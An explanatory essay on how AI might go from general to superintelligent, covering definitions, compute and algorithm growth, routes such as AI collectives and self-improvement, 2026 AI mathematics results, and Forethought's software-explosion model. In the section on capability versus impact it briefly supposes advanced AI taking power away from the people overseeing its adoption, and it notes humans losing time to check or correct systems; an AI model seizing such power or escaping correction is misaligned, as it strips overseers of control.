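# From artificial general intelligence to superintelligence: speed, thresholds and human oversight

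## What do AGI and superintelligence mean, and what lies between them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) is a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Researchers call the period between the two a takeoff, and describe it as fast if it lasts months or less and slow if it lasts years or decades. Much of the interest in that period comes from the possibility that AI systems will do the research that produces better AI systems, so that each advance brings the next one sooner. People would then have little time to check what the new systems do or to correct them. None of these terms has an agreed definition, and a forecast can move by decades depending on which definition the forecaster uses.

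### Good's argument

The idea of superintelligence is older than the current vocabulary. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than people can. That machine can then design an even better one, and the process repeats. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

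Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. A machine that beats every human designer may still struggle to improve much on its own design, and the gains may shrink from one generation to the next. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of ability, the second half a unit, the third a quarter, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but the total gain never exceeds two units. Most of the later dispute about speed depends on whether AI research behaves like this, which is an empirical question.

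Good's argument also starts with a machine already far more intelligent than any person. He had little more than a guess about how to get from human-level machines to that point, a range researchers now try to map. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost".

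Good's record as a forecaster is mixed. He thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century. He also expected it to use a very large artificial neural network that learned from positive and negative reinforcement, which is roughly how developers build AI today. He thought the machine's value to the world would be enormous in magnitude, but added that "the sign is uncertain".

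### Where the lines fall

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper mostly from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, places AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. That is a fairly low bar for the field. A report on takeoff speeds from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reserves the term for AI that can perform roughly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, uses it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A system could meet the DeepMind definition years before it met either of the others.

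Genewein and colleagues deliberately set a high bar for ASI. It must reliably outperform a large group of human experts on virtually any task, in a tenth of the time or less. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The group works on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. Systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level but does nothing else, do not qualify.

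The definition limits people to the tools of 2010 because better tools make people more capable, which would keep raising the standard an ASI has to meet. In the extreme case, a group of people could match an ASI on any task by first inventing an ASI and then giving it the task. They could not do this with 2010 tools and ten years to work. Nobody can ever run this comparison, so the definition makes the meaning of "superintelligence" precise but does not provide a usable test.

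Good's ultraintelligent machine falls somewhere between AGI and superintelligence, since it has to beat the cleverest individual and Good did not mention organisations. A system that performs at expert level in every domain, but no higher, also falls between the two. Genewein and colleagues concede that such a system would arguably already be a kind of superintelligence, and decline to give it a separate name.

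They also considered a stricter definition, which they call "human obsolescence". Under it, a system is superintelligent when it does virtually as well alone as it does working with a large group of people. This bar could be much higher, because people who work with a powerful AI may go on adding something long after the AI has overtaken people who work without it. The authors set the definition aside partly for that reason. They also thought it wrongly suggested that people would be obsolete, because even if people had no cognitive work left to contribute, someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

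### A scale without a human mark

The lines can be this rough because of an older paper by two of the same authors. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) treats intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expresses that ability as a number. An agent is anything that acts. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Its result in a given environment is its expected total reward, which never exceeds 1.

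The range of environments is every one that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so a plain average is impossible and some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They measure an environment's complexity, K, as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and every extra bit halves the weight. The score of an agent π is then

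Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in environment μ and the sum runs over all the environments.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does very badly on this scale. It can only play chess, and if a description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to its score. A crude learner scores higher even if it only keeps a table of which actions brought reward after which observations, because it gets a little reward in almost every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every possible environment, weighs each by its simplicity and by the evidence so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI. K can't be calculated exactly either, so nobody can measure scores on this scale precisely.

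The intelligence scale is continuous and has no special point at human level. Legg and Hutter did not know where a person would fall on it, and wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. AGI and ASI are therefore points on the scale that researchers choose by convention. Genewein and colleagues require only that these points be far apart. AI could move along the scale at any speed, so a continuous scale does not imply a gradual takeoff.

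*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the scale's idea of measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies its weights. This is a real difficulty, because different weights could reverse the ranking of two agents. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects instead to using humans as the standard, arguing that people differ too much from one another and that their abilities are adapted to a narrow range of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) starts from the same point and proposes replacing the human standard with a measure of how quickly a system learns new and important tasks.

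These objections weaken the view that AGI is a natural boundary, like the boiling point of water. They are weaker when the question is when machines could replace or surpass people, because people are then the right comparison.

### Uneven ability

Real AI systems do not advance evenly across tasks. A system can be far better than people at one task and worse than them at another that looks much the same, a profile researchers call jagged. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar.

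By late 2026, AI is very capable in its strongest areas. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI, working on its own, found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted the repairs. In another case, AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two averaged 65% on the graders' checklists (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Newer models also fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Eleven tasks from one organisation is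 a small sample. Epoch's employees are also not median people, so a model could fail this test and still be close to AGI on DeepMind's definition.

The gaps in AI ability have become harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick thought the result would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. But the first version was joyless, the second was a children's game, and the model explained why lines of poetry worked without considering what Auden had written about them. Each problem took minutes to fix, but the model had not identified any of them itself.

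The first AGI would resemble an average person very little, partly because its abilities would be uneven. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, and treats a lag behind people in any one of them as proof that a system lacks human generality. On that view, a system becomes an AGI only once its weakest faculty matches people's, and by then its strongest may have been superhuman for years. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be uneven in this way. Its owners could also copy it, memories included, as many times as their computers allowed. So on many tasks it would already have covered much of the distance to superintelligence.

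### What takes off

Writers measure takeoff between different points. Open Philanthropy counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. This takeoff ends roughly where AGI begins. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is the more common usage. An estimate of three years for one interval therefore can't be applied to the other.

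A second, more important distinction is between capability and impact. The Open Philanthropy measure is one of capability, because it is defined by what AI "could" do given enough computers to run it. An impact takeoff is the change in the world that follows. An AI that can do all of an accountant's work has no impact until firms adopt it, and caution or regulation can delay adoption for a long time.

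In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as capability, it was 2116. The wording of the questions can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, so it may explain some of the 69-year gap, but hardly all of it.

Open Philanthropy generally expects delays in deployment to make the impact takeoff slower than the capability takeoff. But AI well above human level might remove those delays, either by speeding up its own adoption or by taking power away from the people responsible for them. Most of the impact would then come suddenly and late. In the same report, Open Philanthropy considers it plausible that AI capable of killing everyone could exist before AI adds $10 trillion a year to the world economy, in which case economic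 statistics would be a poor warning of the danger.

### Effective compute

Capability has no agreed unit, so forecasters often track an input to it, such as effective compute, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method gets the same result with half the computation, it doubles the effective compute of every existing chip. Open Philanthropy expresses the effective compute of a training run as software quality times computation per dollar times dollars spent.

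Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast each factor grows:

- Better hardware has raised the computation per dollar by about 1.5 times a year, for six decades.
- Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade.
- Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. The evidence includes the falling cost of matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

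The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. The two physical factors alone multiply to 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth so far in the computation used in the largest training runs. The algorithmic factor is the least certain. One recent estimate is six, which would raise the product to 22.5.

Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Spending can hardly keep growing this fast for that long, but even if it stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of a given piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. At that rate, computation that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in a decade. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms supply about 45% of the yearly growth, spending 38% and hardware 17%. The largest share therefore comes from software research, which needs no new factories and which AI systems can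 help do.

It is unknown how much this growth in effective compute will increase AI's ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times the effective compute of the last, tenfold annual growth yields one step a year and progress is steady. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues consider both cases, and anything between them, possible. Both cases assume that effective compute keeps growing at the same rate, but AI that speeds up AI research would raise that rate.

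## By what routes could a general system become superintelligent, and what could block them?

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AGI-level agents, and AI that improves AI. Developers can follow all four at once, and progress on one helps the others. For instance, a more efficient algorithm reduces the computing power needed to run a large collective. They think it implausible that AI would reach human level and stop there, because several obstacles would have to prove insurmountable at the same point. They expect, with low confidence, that AI will either stall before AGI or pass through it fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence.

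### What computing power does for a digital mind

An AI system runs on a computer, so faster hardware lets the system itself think faster or explore more possibilities in parallel, whereas people benefit only as users. AI systems can also read and write faster than people, and current language models take in several books in seconds. Their working memory can grow with the hardware, and they already memorise large parts of the internet.

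An AI system can be copied exactly, so a developer can spread expertise without training each copy separately. A country that wants a thousand more chip designers has to educate them for years, but an AI developer could train one system in chip design and run a thousand copies. It could also pause the copies when there was no work for them, without losing their expertise.

Copies can also pool their experience. When a neural network learns from an example, the training method computes a small adjustment to each of the numbers inside it. If a thousand identical copies work on different problems, the developer can average their adjustments and apply the result to all of them, so each copy gains from the experience of the other 999. To share what they have learned, people have to put it into words, and much of it is lost.

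That loss may have a benefit. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people have to reduce the world to a few abstractions because they communicate slowly, and that a machine without that limit may never learn to do so. AI systems pick up many human abstractions from human writing, but it is less clear that they could form their own.

### More compute and data

The most familiar route is to keep training larger models on more data with more computation, as developers have done for a decade. A model's prediction error has fallen roughly as a power of the computation used, so each tenfold increase cuts the error by about the same fraction. If the exponent were 0.05, ten times the computation would cut the error by 11%, and a thousand times by 29%. Such a curve has no special point at the human level, which is one reason to think that scaling could carry AI past it.

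A more general argument treats intelligence as search. Learning is a search through possible explanations, and planning is a search through possible futures, so more computation should mean more intelligence. But brute force fails even in chess, where strong programs examine only a tiny fraction of the possible lines of play and rely on good ways of judging which moves deserve attention. Genewein and colleagues conclude that computation alone would be enough in theory, but in practice it must be combined with better methods.

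The main uncertainty is how a given fall in error will affect a model's abilities. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, although this may be partly due to how researchers score the tests.

Data could run out before computation does. Developers may exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade. Images and video will last longer, but people can't produce text, images or video as fast as models have grown. The obvious remedy is to have AI generate the data, and DeepMind's AlphaZero shows how well this can work. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. At each move, it searched ahead to find better moves than its neural network would have picked without the search. The network then learned to pick those moves directly. Many rounds of this took it far beyond human play.

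When researchers train each generation of a model on the unfiltered output of the last, the models can also get worse and their output less varied, an effect known as model collapse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites work in which even a tiny share of such data stopped larger training sets from improving the model.

AlphaZero, however, could use the rules of the game to determine who had won. Tests serve the same purpose in programming, and in mathematics a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. A shortage of human data should therefore matter least in mathematics and programming, and most in fields where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Such a shortage would slow progress through scaling but not stop it, and would make AI's abilities even more uneven.

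### New kinds of algorithm

Developers currently build a language model by training a transformer, a type of neural network, to predict text, then training it further on instructions and on tasks with rewards. Within the last year, this later training has begun to use as much computing power as the first stage, or more. Developers fix the model's internal numbers before release, so although it can look things up and keep notes, it doesn't go on learning as an employee would.

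Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this recipe will not reach AGI as it stands. Many researchers are working on the missing parts, such as continual learning, much longer memory and better decisions over many steps. Genewein and colleagues treat these additions as an evolution of the present approach, whereas a change of paradigm would replace it, perhaps with hardware that works more like neurons or with systems that learn from rewards from the start.

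The best reason to expect much from new algorithms is that, in theory, they could be far better than the present ones. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, makes better use of its data on average than any other agent could. No one knows how to turn it into a practical design, but it shows that the limit on learning is well above superintelligence as the authors define it. Arguably, the present approach could also go a long way towards this limit, because a network that predicts a broad enough range of data already roughly approximates AIXI's method of prediction.

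Forecasting a new paradigm is close to impossible. Recognising one may also be hard, because its advantages might appear only at large scale, and reaching that scale would be expensive with hardware and software built for the old approach.

The obstacle on this route is that some flaws may be inherent in learning from records of what people did. Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic after seeing a test result that never enters the written record. A model trained on many such records learns that patients who are given antibiotics tend to have bacterial infections. When it later prescribes an antibiotic, it may treat that prescription as evidence that the patient has an infection. More records of the same kind won't correct the mistake, because they also leave out what the doctor knew, so the model has to learn from the outcomes of its own actions.

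Invented facts and vulnerability to hidden instructions may have similarly deep causes. However, all these problems have eased somewhat with each generation of models, without any change of paradigm. AI short of AGI may also help researchers find a new paradigm if they need one. This progress is encouraging, but it could still level off before the problems disappear.

### Collectives of AGI-level agents

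A large company can design an airliner, which no one person could do alone. A collective of AI agents could surpass its members in the same way, by dividing a problem, working on the parts in parallel and checking the results. Someone might plan the collective like a company, or it might grow out of a market in which agents buy services from one another. This route is attractive because no individual system has to become more intelligent than a person. AI agents might also coordinate more easily than people do. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because nobody can talk to 50,000 employees, whereas an AI chief executive more or less could.

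Numbers would come quickly. Suppose a company can afford to run 1,000 copies of an AGI, and the cost of running each copy falls fourfold a year, the cautious rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate. After t years the same budget runs 1,000 × 4^t copies:

| Years from now | Cost per copy, compared with today | Copies on the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 64,000 |
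| 5 | 1/1,024 | 1,024,000 |

Since 2023, the price of reaching a given score on reasoning, mathematics and science tests has fallen faster than this, by about thirteenfold a year on one estimate. At that rate the company would have 2.2 million copies after three years. But part of the fall comes from competition between sellers, who cannot cut their margins indefinitely.

Over the ten years in the definition of superintelligence, a group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years of work. Matching that in one year at human working speed would take about 200,000 copies, which the company could afford before the end of the fourth year.

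This comparison only counts hours of work. The copies have roughly the ability of a median person, while the group consists of experts, and many problems don't divide into 200,000 parts. The company might also prefer a better system that costs far more to run, and the number of copies would then grow much more slowly.

The main uncertainty on this route is how much extra copies add. Human groups gain from working in parallel and from having members who know different things, but copies of one model may all miss the same mistake. The few examples so far are encouraging. In August 2026 Anthropic's AI, Claude, made a large advance on a problem about prime numbers. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, it went through 650 ideas that failed and delegated the vetting to 60 subordinate copies of itself. Without a comparable attempt by a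 single copy on the same computing budget, it is hard to say how much the division of labour contributed.

### Three forms of self-improvement

AI systems already contribute to the research that produces better AI. Even an AGI that was only as good at research as a person could contribute much more, because its owners could run many fast copies of it. That is the best reason to think recursive self-improvement could lead to superintelligence. Whether the process would speed up or fade depends partly on how quickly research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three forms of recursive self-improvement, each with a parallel in human history.

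**Better code and designs** correspond to genetic evolution. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to a program, and automatic tests select the versions that work best. The system found faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to circuits in production chips. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, so these gains can make AI cheaper. An AI system's code can change in an afternoon, while human genes change over many generations, so improvements to code and designs may matter much more for AI than genetic evolution has for people since our species appeared.

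**Better data and tools** correspond to culture. A proof, a program or a good set of notes saves effort for whoever needs it next, and developers can train the next model on it. SkillRL (2026) is a small-scale example in which an agent builds up a library of reusable skills.

**Better division of labour** lets a group do more with the same resources. Einstein could not have found general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, however many physics books he owned. Claude and its 60 checkers are a recent example of AI dividing up work, but a weak example of self-improvement. For the gains to compound, the resources saved by specialising would have to be used to run more agents, which could then specialise further. The paper suggests that today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel, and that their specialisation is often superficial.

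We have no historical precedent for predicting how far such loops will run. The small ones researchers have built usually level off early. Zhang and colleagues describe Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers. The method stops helping after a few rounds, and models that revise their reasoning without outside feedback often make it worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, depends on tests that people chose. Zhang and colleagues find no deployed system that has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

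Some of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and much of it concerns a single model learning without outside feedback. AI research as a whole has plenty of outside feedback, because researchers can test whether a new training method produces a better model. The early plateaus are therefore weak evidence about AI research. They are better evidence that a self-improvement loop needs reliable tests, and these become hard to provide once AI's work exceeds what people can judge.

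### Can AI form new concepts?

Since current systems learn mostly from human writing, they may only be able to rearrange human ideas. The DeepMind researcher Alexander Lerchner argues that computation manipulates symbols, and that only a being with experience of the world can determine what those symbols stand for. If he is right, a model that has read about force could use the concept but could never have invented it. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but limited to the science known before Newton, and think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity.

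Lerchner's argument supports this conclusion only indirectly. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) explains that the argument is directed against the claim that AI systems could be conscious. To derive a limit on science from it, one must also assume that only a conscious being can form a new concept. A system that found a useful new category by trial and error would refute that assumption, whether or not it experienced anything.

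The thought experiment is also unfair, because no one alive before Newton could have reached general relativity either. That took generations of people, new instruments and many failed theories. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a better test, which is to give an AI what Einstein knew and see whether it finds general relativity. He thought the AI of the time would fail. Researchers have since built models with suitably old training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several whose text ends between 1875 and 1930. The largest has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far fewer than leading models have, so it would prove little if one of these models failed the test.

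The mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 is better evidence, because there is a lot of it and computers can check much of it. Some of it can't be recall. The First Proof project gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Terence Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that expert referees accepted at least one AI solution for seven of the ten problems.

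Solving a problem doesn't always require a new idea, however. Some of the most admired results combined old ones. One such result concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős had conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n. In May 2026 a model from OpenAI disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. The construction depends on an unexpected link between this geometry problem and algebraic number theory. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers judged the result worthy of the strongest journals.

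Claude's August result, on the Riemann hypothesis, goes further. The hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", and that Claude seemed to have supplied one. Anthropic acknowledges that the proof draws heavily on human work going back to 1973, though most human proofs also rely heavily on earlier work.

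The largest sample is from October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers on 372 groups of problems. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for new ideas in 38 of these groups, mostly on famous problems. Many of the proofs apply a known theorem in an unexpected place. One uses a 1983 result about a peculiar kind of function to settle a long-open question about an algebraic object called Thompson's group. Others use techniques for which Xie found no precedent. For example, the AI proved that five colours are not enough to colour every point of the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. It did so by showing that if any such colouring exists, a much better-behaved one must exist too.

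Xie also used a lemma from one of the proofs, about a simple kind of logic circuit, to prove a new theorem about more complex circuits. This shows that the idea is useful beyond its original problem. But Xie's judgements about which ideas are new are provisional, because AI did the initial reading and comparison, and several techniques turned out to closely resemble earlier human work that the papers did not cite. Xie found no new foundational theory of the kind that reorganises a whole field.

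The most famous AI proof can't yet settle whether AI can produce new mathematical concepts. The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude completed in November, exists as millions of lines of Lean. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library have full confidence in the proof, but that mathematicians can't read it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "We don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof that gives people no insight hardly counts as one. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics, and the proof could still contain new concepts that nobody has recognised.

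All this is strong evidence against the claim that AI can only rearrange human ideas. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that AI can't create a new framework for a whole field. Tao treats building theories as separate from solving problems and at least as important, and he notes that AI's success depends on theories that people refined over centuries. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a study of proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, found that AI tends to build up from basic tools where it could cite a more advanced result. A system that works like this may have less need to invent intermediate concepts.

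But the AI systems in these cases were trying to settle particular problems, and people can take decades to recognise an important new theory. Mathematical problems also can't test whether AI could find a concept like force in raw observations, because they are already stated in symbols. If the barrier is real, it would limit individual systems more than collectives, which could still outperform human organisations through numbers and speed.

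### Experiments in the physical world

A new idea in physics or biology has to be tested against the world, which takes time because cells divide and chemicals react at their own pace. Simulation can replace some experiments, but not where the system is too complex to model accurately, as with a new organism or the weather over a long period. An AI could propose a thousand theories in a day and then wait years for the results. Genewein and colleagues point out that if AI needs such experiments to form new concepts, its intelligence might grow only as fast as experimental science.

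This limit also applies to the tenfold speed in their definition of superintelligence. If a medical trial has to follow patients for five years, no system can complete it in six months, however intelligent it is. A system could be superintelligent on "virtually all" tasks and still fail to reach that speed on this one.

A more capable researcher can choose better hypotheses, run more experiments in parallel and learn more from each, so discoveries should come faster even if each experiment takes just as long. Experimental delays also affect some parts of AI research much more than others. Making a better chip involves factories and materials, whereas testing a better training method takes time and chips but no laboratory.

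## When does AI doing AI research make progress accelerate?

Forecasters often study software self-improvement separately because it could move fastest. They assume the stock of chips stays fixed and AI advances only through better algorithms, data and methods. If progress keeps accelerating under those conditions, they call it a software intelligence explosion. But progress could slow as the easy ideas run out.

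*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives a simple example. Some chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Although the workforce doubles every time, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress fizzles out.

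Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and if the pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Taken literally, this pattern makes the doublings infinitely fast after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce, so by less than a factor of two.

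### The model

Economists call the general version a semi-endogenous growth model. Technology improves through research, but research gets harder, so steady progress needs a growing number of researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) applies it to AI. S is the level of software, and an improvement doubles S if it is as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers the chips can run. In slightly simplified form, the model is

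growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

where R is research input, L is labour, C is the computing power available for experiments, and a is a constant. The other three symbols describe how research works:

- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it were zero, a fixed research effort would improve software by the same percentage every year. Above zero, the percentage falls as software improves.
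- λ allows for duplicated work. At 0.6, doubling the research input speeds up progress by about 52%, because researchers working in parallel partly repeat one another.
- α is the weight of labour in research. At 0.5, labour and computing power for experiments count equally.

While people do the research, L depends on how many of them companies hire. Once AI does all of it, L grows in proportion to S, because better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips. With C fixed, the growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λα−β). Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(β−λα). The doublings get shorter if λα is larger than β, or in other words if

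r = λα / β

is above 1. At exactly 1, software grows at a steady percentage rate, and below 1 its growth slows down. Forethought's central values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, so r is 1.2 and the second doubling takes about 97% as long as the first.

### Estimating r from human research

The ratio r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate it before AI does all the research. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort has grown, the extra effort must have just offset new ideas getting harder to find. In that case, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

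In its March 2025 report, Forethought estimated r for computer algorithms in general. Their efficiency on large problems had grown by a median of 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, which Forethought tells readers to treat with great caution.

The best data come from image recognition, where the computation needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI compared this with the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought also allowed for improvements that these figures exclude, and estimated r at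 1 to 4. It then lowered this range to about 0.5 to 2, because the computing power available to researchers grew every year in the past but would not grow in this scenario.

In August 2025, Forethought started again from the 1.4 for image recognition and adjusted it step by step:

| Adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
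| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, with its own easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse in the years before full automation | 1.2 |

The two upward adjustments together almost triple the estimate, and the evidence for them is thin. The first is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without the upward adjustments, the same deductions would lower r to about 0.4. Forethought separately estimated r at 1 to 2 for efficiency gains alone, without a deduction for fixed hardware. Its final range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, includes both progress that soon slows and progress that accelerates sharply.

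### The first year, doubling by doubling

The simulation starts when AI research becomes fully automated. Forethought defines this as the point at which an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company then has 900 times as much research labour, but in the model progress becomes only about 15 times faster. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by a further 30^0.5, or 5.5. The second factor is larger because a faster researcher does not duplicate anyone's work.

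A survey of five AI researchers implied that software progress would speed up by a factor of 10 or 28, depending on how the interviewers phrased the question. Forethought chose a lower range, 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

Software progress also has a ceiling, because hardware limits what even the best program can do. Forethought guesses that training could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after full automation. The first few orders of magnitude come from a comparison with people, who learn over a lifetime using perhaps a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to train an AI that can automate the research. The rest come from a list of ways to improve on human learning, such as better teaching material and more years of study. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so this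 gain would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. In the model, r falls by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling.

The calculation can be done by hand. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling take 11.4 days. The median distance to the ceiling is 11 years of AI progress. Software accounts for only half of recent progress, so covering that distance with software alone would take 22 years at the old pace, or 88 doublings at four a year. r falls by 1.2/88, or about 0.014, with each doubling. The next doubling time is the current one multiplied by 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)), where 0.3 is λα.

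| Doubling | r | Days it takes | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 | 11 |
| 2nd | 1.19 | 11.0 | 22 |
| 3rd | 1.17 | 10.7 | 33 |
| 4th | 1.16 | 10.3 | 43 |
| 5th | 1.15 | 10.1 | 54 |
| 10th | 1.08 | 9.0 | 100 |
| 15th | 1.01 | 8.6 | 144 |
| 25th | 0.87 | 9.7 | 233 |
| 35th | 0.74 | 15.8 | 357 |

After the 15th doubling, r drops below 1 and progress begins to slow. At its peak, progress is only a third faster than on the first day. About 35 doublings occur over the year, equal to 4.4 years of AI progress. A constant doubling time of 11.4 days would have produced 32 doublings, or 4.0 years of progress. With these values, nearly all the extra progress comes from the initial jump, and the acceleration adds less than half a year.

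Other starting values give very different results:

| Initial speed-up | r at the start | Doublings in the first year | Equivalent years of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 35 | 4.4 |
| 32 | 1.2 | 53 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 24 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 82 | 10 |

If r starts at exactly 1, the loop never accelerates, but about three years of AI progress still happen in one year. Whether r is above 1 therefore matters less than its prominence in the debate suggests. But the initial speed-up fades quickly if r is low, and fitting ten years of progress into one requires a high r.

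Forethought ran many such simulations with values drawn at random from its ranges. In about 60% of them, at least three years of AI progress happened in one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. In about 40%, three years of progress happened in four months. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to ChatGPT.

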